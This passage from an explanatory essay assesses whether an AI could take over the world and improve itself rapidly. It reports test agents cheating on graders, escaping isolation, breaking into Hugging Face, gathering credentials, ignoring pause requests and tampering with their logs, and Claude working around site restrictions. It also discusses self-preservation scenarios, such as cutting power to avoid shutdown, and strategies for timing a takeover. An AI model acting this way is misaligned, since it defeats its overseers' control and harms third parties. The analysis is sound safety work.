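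Unlike the orbit network, these agents can find the rules behind what they see and use them to plan. But the games are much simpler than the world. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that each game has a fixed goal. The characters in them don't lie or seek outside help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit world models, was pleased to see GPT-6 Astra build them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is, and that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

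### Can a machine model a society?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that machines will never get much further with the real world. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is about human-level AI in general, but its argument applies directly to takeover. In outline, it goes like this:

1. To match human intelligence, or to control people, a machine would need an adequate mathematical model of human minds and societies.
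2. Minds and societies are complex systems. Their parts change over time, and so do the ways in which the parts affect one another.
3. We can write adequate mathematical models only of simpler systems, such as a car engine or the solar system.
4. Machine learning can't fill the gap, because it relies on the future resembling the data from which the machine learned.

The stock market illustrates the second and fourth steps. Unlike an engine, it can change its behaviour because someone has understood it. If a program discovers that airline shares tend to rise on Fridays, its owner will buy them on Thursdays. Other traders will notice and do the same, and the pattern will disappear.

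Landgrebe and Smith are largely right about the second step, but the first is weak. Nobody has an adequate mathematical model of a society, yet some people win elections and others stage successful coups. They rely on rough knowledge of what people want and fear, and they watch what happens. If people can gain power this way, the lack of a mathematical model would not by itself stop a machine from doing so.

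Machines can also acquire abilities without anyone first writing a model of the system involved. Today's language models hold long conversations on almost any subject, although their developers never wrote a theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language, could answer that this is only imitation, but imitated persuasion would still change what people do.

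The theorem of Richens and colleagues links competence at long goals to an accurate world model, but it doesn't support the first step, because an accurate model in the theorem's sense only has to get the probabilities right. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel and makes money without being able to predict a single spin. An AI could likewise have the best possible model of a society and still be surprised often, though its human opponents would be surprised too.

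### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, put forward a more precise limit in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). His argument relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially, so no intelligence, however great, can predict the system far ahead. If δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error you can tolerate and λ is the rate at which errors grow, your predictions are useful for a time of roughly

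$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because of the logarithm, enormous improvements in measurement extend the forecast only slightly. One of Heninger's examples is pinball, where each bounce off a round pin magnifies any error in the ball's predicted path. Suppose each bounce makes the error five times larger. If you know the ball's starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre, your prediction will be off by about 30 centimetres after five bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would still leave you off by about 60 centimetres after fourteen bounces. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would still lack the ball's exact position.

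Weather forecasters have the same problem, and detailed forecasts become useless beyond about two weeks. Some human affairs are probably similarly hard to predict. A close election may depend on whether it rains in one city, and a war may start because a driver takes a wrong turn. An AI whose plan depended on predicting such details years in advance would fail.

Many things a planner needs to know are not chaotic, though. No one can forecast the exact temperature in Chicago at noon on 10 July next year, but it will almost certainly be higher than on 10 January. We can predict just as safely that most employees will turn up for work on Monday and that a company will want to cut its costs. Chaos rules out plans that need precise forecasts of distant events, but we can't infer from this how many successful plans need such forecasts.

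### Keeping power without long forecasts

A good pinball player can't predict fourteen bounces either. She waits until the ball comes near a flipper and hits it back up the table. Suppose again that every bounce makes an error five times larger, but that you can remove 90% of the error after each bounce. Each round then multiplies the error by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the error halves. You need to see the ball and be able to move it, but you don't have to predict where it will be in a minute.

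Institutions keep control in much the same way. A central bank can't reliably predict recessions, but it can cut interest rates when one begins. A dictator doesn't know which of his officers will plot against him, so he sets up several security services and has them spy on one another. If one misses a plot, another may find it.

This also bears on Huemer's doubt, in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, that software could arrive at a plan for human extinction by accident. He argues that the plan would need countermeasures for everything people might do to survive, so the machine would have to follow an "extremely specific, narrow path". This is a convincing argument against extinction by programming error. But a goal-directed system doesn't need to work out the whole path at the start, because it can choose each step in response to what people have just done.

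But feedback helps an AI only if it can keep acting after a mistake. A government that fails to prevent a riot can send more police the next day, whereas an AI still under human control might be shut down after its first suspicious act. The limits of the AI's predictions would therefore matter most at the start of a takeover and much less once it had secured some power.

Backup plans have a weakness too, because they can all fail for the same reason. If three plans each have a 50% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. But if they all depend on the same false belief about how engineers will react to an alarm, one mistake defeats all three, and the chance of total failure could be close to 50%. An AI with a consistent blind spot, like the ones that Kelly and colleagues found, might not detect that its backup plans shared it.

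### Does a partial model protect us?

The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a partial model of the road. It could follow lanes and avoid other cars, but it failed to predict that a woman pushing a bicycle would walk into its path. Huemer suspects that the software was trained on examples of pedestrians and cyclists but not of people walking beside a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change, it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

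Better knowledge of people would have made that car safer, but it would make a hostile AI more dangerous. An AI has to understand the relevant parts of the world well to seize power and keep it, so the gaps in current world models give some protection against takeover. They also make it more likely that an AI will cause accidents by misunderstanding the world, as the car did. The kind of error that Huemer fears in weapons software might start a war that kills millions of people without putting any AI in control.

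A poor world model might also lead an AI to attempt a takeover that has no chance of success. Suppose an AI wants to avoid being shut down and wrongly believes that its operators will give in if it cuts off a city's electricity. They refuse and delete it, but by then people have died in hospitals. A more accurate model might have deterred it. So limited understanding makes a successful takeover less likely, but a failed one could still hurt people.

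How much these gaps protect us depends on where they are. An AI that wanted to escape from a company's computers would need to understand the company's software and security staff, but it could do so even if it were bad at counting coffee mugs. An AI that wanted to control humanity's future would need to understand much more, including persuasion, the reactions of governments and armies, and the physical supply of electricity and spare parts. It could be better than any human with computer systems and still fail because it misjudged one of these.

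People often overlook this when a model does something spectacular. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accuses those who drew sweeping conclusions from the model's early feats of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. A proof of a famous theorem is good evidence of a model's mathematical ability but weak evidence that it can predict what a general will do.

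To take some made-up numbers, if a takeover required adequate models of five domains, and an AI had an independent 80% chance of being good enough in each, its chance of being good enough in all five would be about 33%. The real figure would be higher if the chances weren't independent, and they probably aren't, since the same training tends to improve many abilities at once. An AI might also avoid its weak areas. If it was bad at controlling robots, for example, it could pay people to do the physical work.

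An AI could also fill gaps in its world model as it acted. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model can learn a domain it knows nothing about after a short period of trial and error. The benchmark's games give immediate, accurate feedback, and a player who loses can try again. Software is similar in many ways, so an AI's models of computer systems are likely to improve quickly. Learning how a government responds to an attempted coup by a machine would be much harder, because no examples exist, practice attempts would expose the AI, and the people involved would be trying to mislead it. An AI might have to rely on analogies with human coups, which could mislead it just as a planet's old elliptical orbit would be a poor guide to its path if the sun lost half its mass.

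## Could an AI that starts under human control gain control of the world?

An AI could understand people and institutions well and still have no way to overpower them. People own the computers it runs on and decide what it can connect to. Michael Huemer argues in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* that these advantages would probably be enough to stop even a hostile superintelligence. He also thinks an AI without real desires would be very unlikely to seriously attempt a takeover.

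### A plan that nobody wrote

Huemer doubts that software could arrive at a plan for human extinction by accident. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs score well. Very few of the possible settings would make a network carry out such a long plan, and Huemer sees no reason why training would happen to produce one of them.

The same reasoning would seem to show that no program could beat a grandmaster at chess. With about 30 legal moves a turn, there are roughly 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 40 moves in a row, and hardly any of them would beat a strong opponent. Chess programs win because they search for good moves during the game, so nobody has to store the winning moves in them beforehand. Likewise, when its training ends, an AI needn't already contain a plan for taking control. It could be dangerous if it was good at working out how to achieve its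 goals and people stood in its way.

This reply works only for systems that search widely enough. Grace imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably, but it would never discover a new way to do so, so Huemer's argument applies to it. The argument also applies to a chess program, which searches only over chess moves.

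Even a system that searches the real world may have no use for a takeover. Someone who only wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time getting rich. Grace adds that controlling the universe would probably help her find romance, but that it would take an absurd amount of effort. A takeover might take an AI much less effort than it would take her, but it would still have to be a better choice than the AI's other options, which depends on the AI's goal and circumstances.

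Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, doubted that language models would go to such extremes. These models learned largely by imitating people, and it is hard to picture one consuming the world to recount its user's paperclips. But developers had begun training them further on problems with checkable answers, much as AlphaZero learned from winning and losing. Salib and Goldstein warned that this could make the models' behaviour less human.

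In July 2026 a large group of AI agents did go to extremes to pass a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck set up an improvised message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to do this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages.

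Most of the agents had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating. They kept going because they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra work did not raise their scores.

The incident is good evidence against Huemer's first argument. Nobody had trained the models to break into Hugging Face, and the agents improvised the plan, dividing up the work and sharing what they found. Training had probably made such behaviour more likely, since OpenAI found that a training run had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

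But the agents were trying to pass a test, and we have no evidence that they were seeking lasting power over anyone. They were also badly organised, and some blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Breaking into a company over several days takes much less planning than holding power against governments that know they are under attack.

### The genius in the cell

Huemer next grants that an AI might want to kill us and asks whether it could. Ted Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, reportedly had an IQ of 167. He was surely smarter than his guards, but that didn't get him out of prison. Huemer thinks Einstein or Newton would have done no better. A genius would beat a guard in a contest of wits if they started from equal positions, but a prisoner in a locked cell starts at too great a disadvantage.

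Grace offers more evidence that intelligence counts for less than people assume. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day fetching a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The ordinary person has more power because of what other people have discovered and built, and because others are willing to trade.

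The weak point of the prison comparison is that a prison doesn't need its prisoners to do anything. An AI company makes money only if its systems can act, so it gives them tools, data and often an internet connection. The AI is more like a prisoner who keeps the prison's accounts and repairs its locks. Prisoners have escaped with much less access than that. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, with tools from a woman who supervised inmates in the tailor shop. Escaping was easier than staying free, and within about three weeks officers had killed one and caught the other.

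Restrictions on what an AI may do are also hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

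These cases show that a model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around, but they don't show it trying to escape or gain power. Anthropic considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in the summer. It found that even in those incidents, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. However, one model continued its attack even after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the target was real.

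The agents at OpenAI went further on each of these points. They worked together and, Chan and colleagues report, tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI was also slow to notice. One of its teams saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what was going on. OpenAI discovered the full story through an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

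Huemer sums up his argument by saying that "intelligence isn't magic". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to this use of "magic". Sceptics once said that AI would become powerful only if someone could magically obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and companies then obtained it by ordinary means. An AI wouldn't need magic to escape if its owners had left it a way out. But Huemer is right that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power, and the agents lost their access once OpenAI understood what they were doing.

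### A knight down

Huemer's last comparison is with chess. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, would almost certainly lose a match to AlphaZero. But Huemer thinks Carlsen would win every time if AlphaZero started without one of its knights, even if it played perfectly. He expects people to give themselves at least as decisive an advantage over AI.

Such games have had mixed results. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, one of the best programs of the time, 5–1 when it played without a knight. Since then, developers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to play with fewer pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games without a knight. Grandmasters do better when they have more time. So "every time" is too strong, though a knight is still a large advantage in a slow game.

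Leela's specially trained versions succeeded by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated, not by calculating more deeply. Complicated positions give a human more chances to go wrong. An ordinary program chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a knight down, it rates every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing between them. Huemer is right that perfect play can't rescue a lost position against someone who makes no mistakes, but against people it helps to know which mistakes they tend to make.

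A struggle for control would differ from chess in ways that help the AI. Chess players take turns, but an AI could act while people were still deciding what to do. If a security team takes twelve hours to look at an alert, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken 4,320 actions by then. An AI could also run many copies of itself, and it could persuade or pay people on the other side to help. People might not even know there was a struggle until the AI had gained a large advantage, whereas chess players always know they are in a game.

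Other differences help people, who can change the rules, call in more players or switch off their opponent's computer. They would also have AI systems of their own. Grace points out that we should compare a hostile AI with people who have the best available tools, rather than with people working unaided.

A recent hacking test shows why the opponent's replies matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

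The models can carry out a long and difficult attack by themselves once someone has told them to. But AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict them, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access at the start than it had intended. Nobody was defending the network either, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against security staff who noticed the attack and fought back. It also doesn't show whether a model would attack a network without being told to.

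### What control would require

To stay in control, an AI would need computing power, electricity, money, physical labour and people's cooperation. It could get these by making people unnecessary or by making sure people kept providing them. AI systems today depend on people for all five, though more for some than for others.

The most capable models run on specialised chips in data centres that companies own and monitor, but an AI wouldn't need its own data centre if it could secretly use part of one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a human researcher a day. If future AI systems worked as well as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than current models, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though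 Chan and colleagues say this could be ten times too high or too low. If the 20 million estimate is right, an AI that diverted just 1% of this capacity would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

That weakens one of Grace's arguments. She observes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Adding an AI somewhat cleverer than him would not have cut the work to a few hours. But a successful AI could run as many copies of itself as the project had workers, if it had enough computers. The copies would still have to wait for experiments, and someone would have to build what they designed.

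An AI would also need people to keep the power on. Data centres have batteries and generators for emergencies, but people deliver the fuel, run the power stations and repair the lines. David Pearce is therefore right that we could switch off a hostile AI at the mains, provided people know that it is hostile and which computers it is running on. Cutting the power would also do more harm as hospitals, banks and water companies come to rely on the same data centres.

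Money is easier to get without permission. An AI can't legally own anything, and Grace expects its earnings to go to its owners, which would keep it from slowly building up a fortune. An AI might get around this through fraud, theft or paid online work under a false name. Salib and Goldstein propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits. They compare people and AIs to rivals for scarce resources, each of which may turn to violence if it expects the other to. An AI that could trade and had legal protection would have more to gain from peace. But these rights would also give a misaligned AI that was only biding its time a legal way to get the money it needed to take control.

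AI systems probably depend on people most for physical labour. They can design a part or write repair instructions, but people still do most of the mining, chipmaking and cable repair. Robots can do some of it, but people build and maintain the robots. Much of the relevant knowledge isn't written down, so an AI couldn't learn it by reading. Grace notes that a factory embodies know-how that even its owner may not be able to explain. An AI could hire people over the internet, but keeping a whole industry going this way would be very expensive and hard to hide.

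The last requirement is cooperation, and an AI with enough of it could get the other four. What people can do depends heavily on whether others employ them, listen to them and recognise their rights. Grace suggests that AI systems might face suspicion, have no vote and own nothing, and so gain little power despite their intelligence. But she also sees a risk that they would talk people into giving them power, for instance by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

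At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of electricity and spare parts, so an AI that understood this and wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to do it. Its dependence on people gives them much less protection if it wants to rule them. Dictators also depend on people to grow their food and guard the streets, and a general strike could bring most of them down. They stay in power because each farmer and soldier is paid or afraid, or doubts that anyone else would join a strike. An AI could stay in power the same way if it first gained enough influence to reward and punish people.

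### Would failed attempts come first?

Another reason for optimism is that weaker AI systems might rebel too early to succeed. People who fear a takeover often say that few possible AIs would have goals that are safe for humanity. Sceptics reply that few could conquer the world either. Eight billion people have general intelligence, and none of them can do it. So AIs with dangerous goals should appear long before any that could win. Some of these weaker AIs would try anyway and fail, and the public would then demand better monitoring, more safety research or a ban.

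A clever AI might wait until it was strong enough to succeed, but in the meantime its developers might replace it or a rival AI with different goals might take control first. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance next year. If it has only a 20% chance of lasting until then, waiting gives it an 8% chance overall, so it does better to act now. If it has a 50% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 20% chance overall, so it does better to wait.

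How much warning we can expect depends on which AIs make an attempt. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *v* the chance that it fails in public. In the remaining cases it fails without anyone noticing. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the probability that we see a public failure before a success is

$$\frac{v}{v+s}$$

If AIs try recklessly, with *s* = 1% and *v* = 50%, the probability that we get a warning first is 98%. If they try only when they have a good chance, with *s* = 50% and *v* = 40%, it falls to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the bullseye argument depends on AIs being impatient or overconfident. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were impatient. They drew attention to themselves by being so active that they caused an outage.

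A warning also has to change what people do. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring its models' reasoning. But in the days after the news broke, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied. According to Axios, researchers think that better security won't be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

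Companies also continue to build stronger systems, so the bullseye argument works only if failures make a takeover harder more quickly than progress in AI makes it easier. Less than five months after the Hugging Face incident, AISI reported that new models could break into a network that the previous generation never could. This doesn't prove that defenders are losing, because they can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, but they have to keep improving their defenses.

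Sceptics also expect any AI to have flaws, especially at a task as far from its training as conquering the world. But companies want AI that can plan strategy, manage large organisations, negotiate and defend computer networks, and these skills would all be useful in a takeover. The sceptics have a stronger argument, which is that specialists usually beat generalists. The winner of a triathlon would lose a swimming race to a champion swimmer. Similarly, a hostile AI might face a thousand safe ones, some of them better than it at detecting intrusions.

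Such guards would help only if they stayed loyal. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A hostile AI might be able to recruit some of its guards this way, particularly if they were copies of the same model with the same weaknesses.

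### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control to an AI that had no aims of its own, because someone else could supply them. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is brilliant at hacking, persuasion and planning operations, but only does what it is told. The agency's director could use it to blackmail politicians, spy on rivals and take over the government. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a sophisticated weapon that also had no aims of its own, though it was not an AI. People chose its target and planned the attack.

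A person would be in charge in this case, so it would not be a takeover by AI, but it could be just as bad for everyone else. Neither Searle's argument about motives nor Huemer's argument about accidental plans is a reason to think it won't happen. Huemer thinks people are the greater danger. He says we are lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, because if a cheap technology could wipe out humanity, somebody would use it. He also worries that people would deliberately disable an AI's safety features.

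Would-be dictators have always needed many helpers. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and officials may leak a plan or leave their posts. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI took over important functions of the state, someone could seize power with far fewer willing helpers. For now, people who direct an AI still have to communicate, buy equipment and give orders, all of which the police and the courts can investigate. They also have limited time to supervise the AI, although they could supervise it less as it became more reliable.

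Companies show how much this need for helpers protects us. Grace notes that large companies pursue profit, can do far more than any individual, and have goals that don't fully match the public's. She suggests that the takeover argument as usually stated, if sound, would seem to show that these companies should have seized control of the world by now. One reason they haven't may be that they consist of people, who can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A company that replaced its staff with AI would lose this check, even if it never intended to.

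An AI could gain control through many sensible human decisions. Suppose a firm lets an AI handle its purchasing, and costs fall. The firm then lets the AI choose suppliers and draft the budget. Managers who overrule the AI usually turn out to be wrong, so they stop, and after some years none of them could do the job themselves. Competitors have to follow or go out of business. Chan and colleagues see the beginnings of this in AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They warn that people less involved in the work may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

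Lack of trust may slow the process. Grace argues that employers will hesitate to give important work to systems whose values they can't check, unless those systems are much better than the alternatives. If people nevertheless hand over one decision after another, they will have given the AI its power, so this wouldn't strictly be a takeover. The AI might not even have sought that power. It would then matter whether people could take the decisions back. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and an organisation that never practised working without its AI might discover that it couldn't do so only when it needed to switch the AI off.

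## Could such an AI improve itself rapidly?

AI systems still depend on people for physical labour and much else, and they understand some parts of the world poorly. These limits would protect us less if an AI could become far more capable before people had time to react. It might become more capable by taking over the research that produces better AI.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

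I. J. Good described this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that such a machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.

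The forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on a date. Chalmers (2010) restated it in *The Singularity* as three premises. The first is that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human. The second is that someone will soon extend it into AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that this AI will lead to superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

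Good's reasoning supports the last premise only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations AI will be about a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%.

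Neither version requires the machine to be conscious. Good defines his machine by what it can do, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Someone who thinks, as Pearce does, that a lack of consciousness limits what a machine can do would have to show that designing AI is one of the tasks that require consciousness.

Chalmers also restates the argument without the concept of intelligence, which some people think is too vague to measure. This version requires only an ability, perhaps programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more of that same ability. Other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, would then grow rapidly only if they increased along with the first.

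He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or might stop others from building them. An AI might also choose not to build a more intelligent successor if doing so wasn't in its interests, for instance because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals.

### How fast could a feedback loop grow?

Good's argument leaves open whether the process would take days or centuries. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics that researchers use to answer this. They often start from one equation:

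$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r$$

Here *A* is AI capability, and the left-hand side is the speed at which it grows. The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and *r* determines how strongly gains in capability speed up further gains. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, the percentage rises as *A* rises, and *A* would become infinite at a finite date.

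To find that date, we add up the time that each small gain takes. If *A* starts at 1, the total is

$$t^*=\int_1^\infty\frac{dA}{kA^r}=\frac{1}{k(r-1)}$$

With *k* equal to 1 per year, the asymptote comes after 2 years if *r* is 1.5 and after 5 years if *r* is 1.2. The table shows how *A* grows in each case.

| Time | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 1.9 years | 6.7 | 11 | 400 |
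| 4 years | 55 | 3,125 | past the asymptote |
| 4.9 years | 134 | 312,500,000 | past the asymptote |

In the first year, the three curves are hard to tell apart. Our measurements are rough, so we might not know which curve AI progress was following until late in the process.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something, such as a physical limit or a shortage of data, would stop the growth before the asymptote. The equation can still be useful if it accurately describes a long stretch of growth before it fails.

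He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without having an asymptote. His example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\log A$$

Suppose AI researchers become more productive as their number, *A*, grows, because they can build on one another's discoveries. If productivity rises with the logarithm of *A*, going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles each one's productivity. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The growth keeps accelerating, but *A* remains finite at all times.

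Such cases are rare among smooth equations like these. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the asymptote. These cases become much more common once we account for improvements arriving in steps.

### The time for one round of improvement

An AI can't benefit from a better design until someone has finished building it. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of self-improvement the "generation time".

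Suppose that in each round *A* grows by its own square. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, which takes two and a half years if each round takes six months. This growth is extremely fast, but *A* is still finite after any number of rounds. If *A* grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity at the end of the first round.

An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the rounds take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, a thousand of them take about seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the first round takes 1 year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

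The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Computer speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI did the research behind these speedups, the first doubling would take two years. The AI would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Speed would become infinite after four years. But a chip factory takes time to build, however fast its designers think. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would eventually grow sixteenfold every year but never become infinite.

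Ord thinks a minimum generation time of this kind is particularly likely. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software around itself, but it will soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades.

He suggests that progress might speed up as AI took over the research and each round got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off. This would still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, a decade of progress would take one year.

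### How much AI research AI systems already do

Chan and colleagues collected evidence in September 2026 on whether the loop has begun. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In August, they completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. That share is lower because research involves more than writing code.

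The best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023 they could manage only tasks that take a person seconds. If the recent trend continues, they will be able to carry out projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But they sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

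Researchers must also judge which experiments are worth running. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Such workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

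Good judgement matters because computing power for experiments is scarce. A company can't double its chips overnight, but it can learn more from the chips it has if an AI chooses better experiments. An AI that chooses experiments well may still be poor at deciding what a company should research.

### Would the research speed up or run out of steam?

As AI improves, it adds to the research workforce, but the remaining discoveries get harder to make. Chan and colleagues measure this balance by the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates as long as this number stays above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

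The best estimates they found, by Ho and Whitfill, are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Values this high would lead to acceleration, but the estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value extends well below 1, in one case down to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues call this number *r*, but it is not quite Ord's *r*. Both come from an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge:

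$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

*L* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as *A* rises. If AI does all the work on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the right-hand side becomes *A* to the power 1 + λ − β. This exponent is Ord's *r*, whereas Chan and colleagues use λ/β.

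Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But the two values of *r* can differ in size. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the other is 2. For the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, both are about 1.39.

From these averages, Chan and colleagues project that after full automation, each doubling of training efficiency through better software would take about 76% as long as the one before. A doubling currently takes about 4.5 months, so the next would take 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

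Ord's analysis suggests caution about the last part of this projection. If the doublings kept getting shorter in the same way, *A* would become infinite after about 19 months. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, whereas training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can improve a model repeatedly after its main training and may find faster ways to train models, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

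The value of λ is another reason for caution. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord points out that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just below 1 and progress wouldn't accelerate. A lower estimate of λ would probably come with a lower estimate of β, so this doesn't rule out an explosion. But the projection depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

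The estimates also come from years in which companies were buying far more computing power. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from having more chips, in which case *r* would be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, so the true value could be higher.

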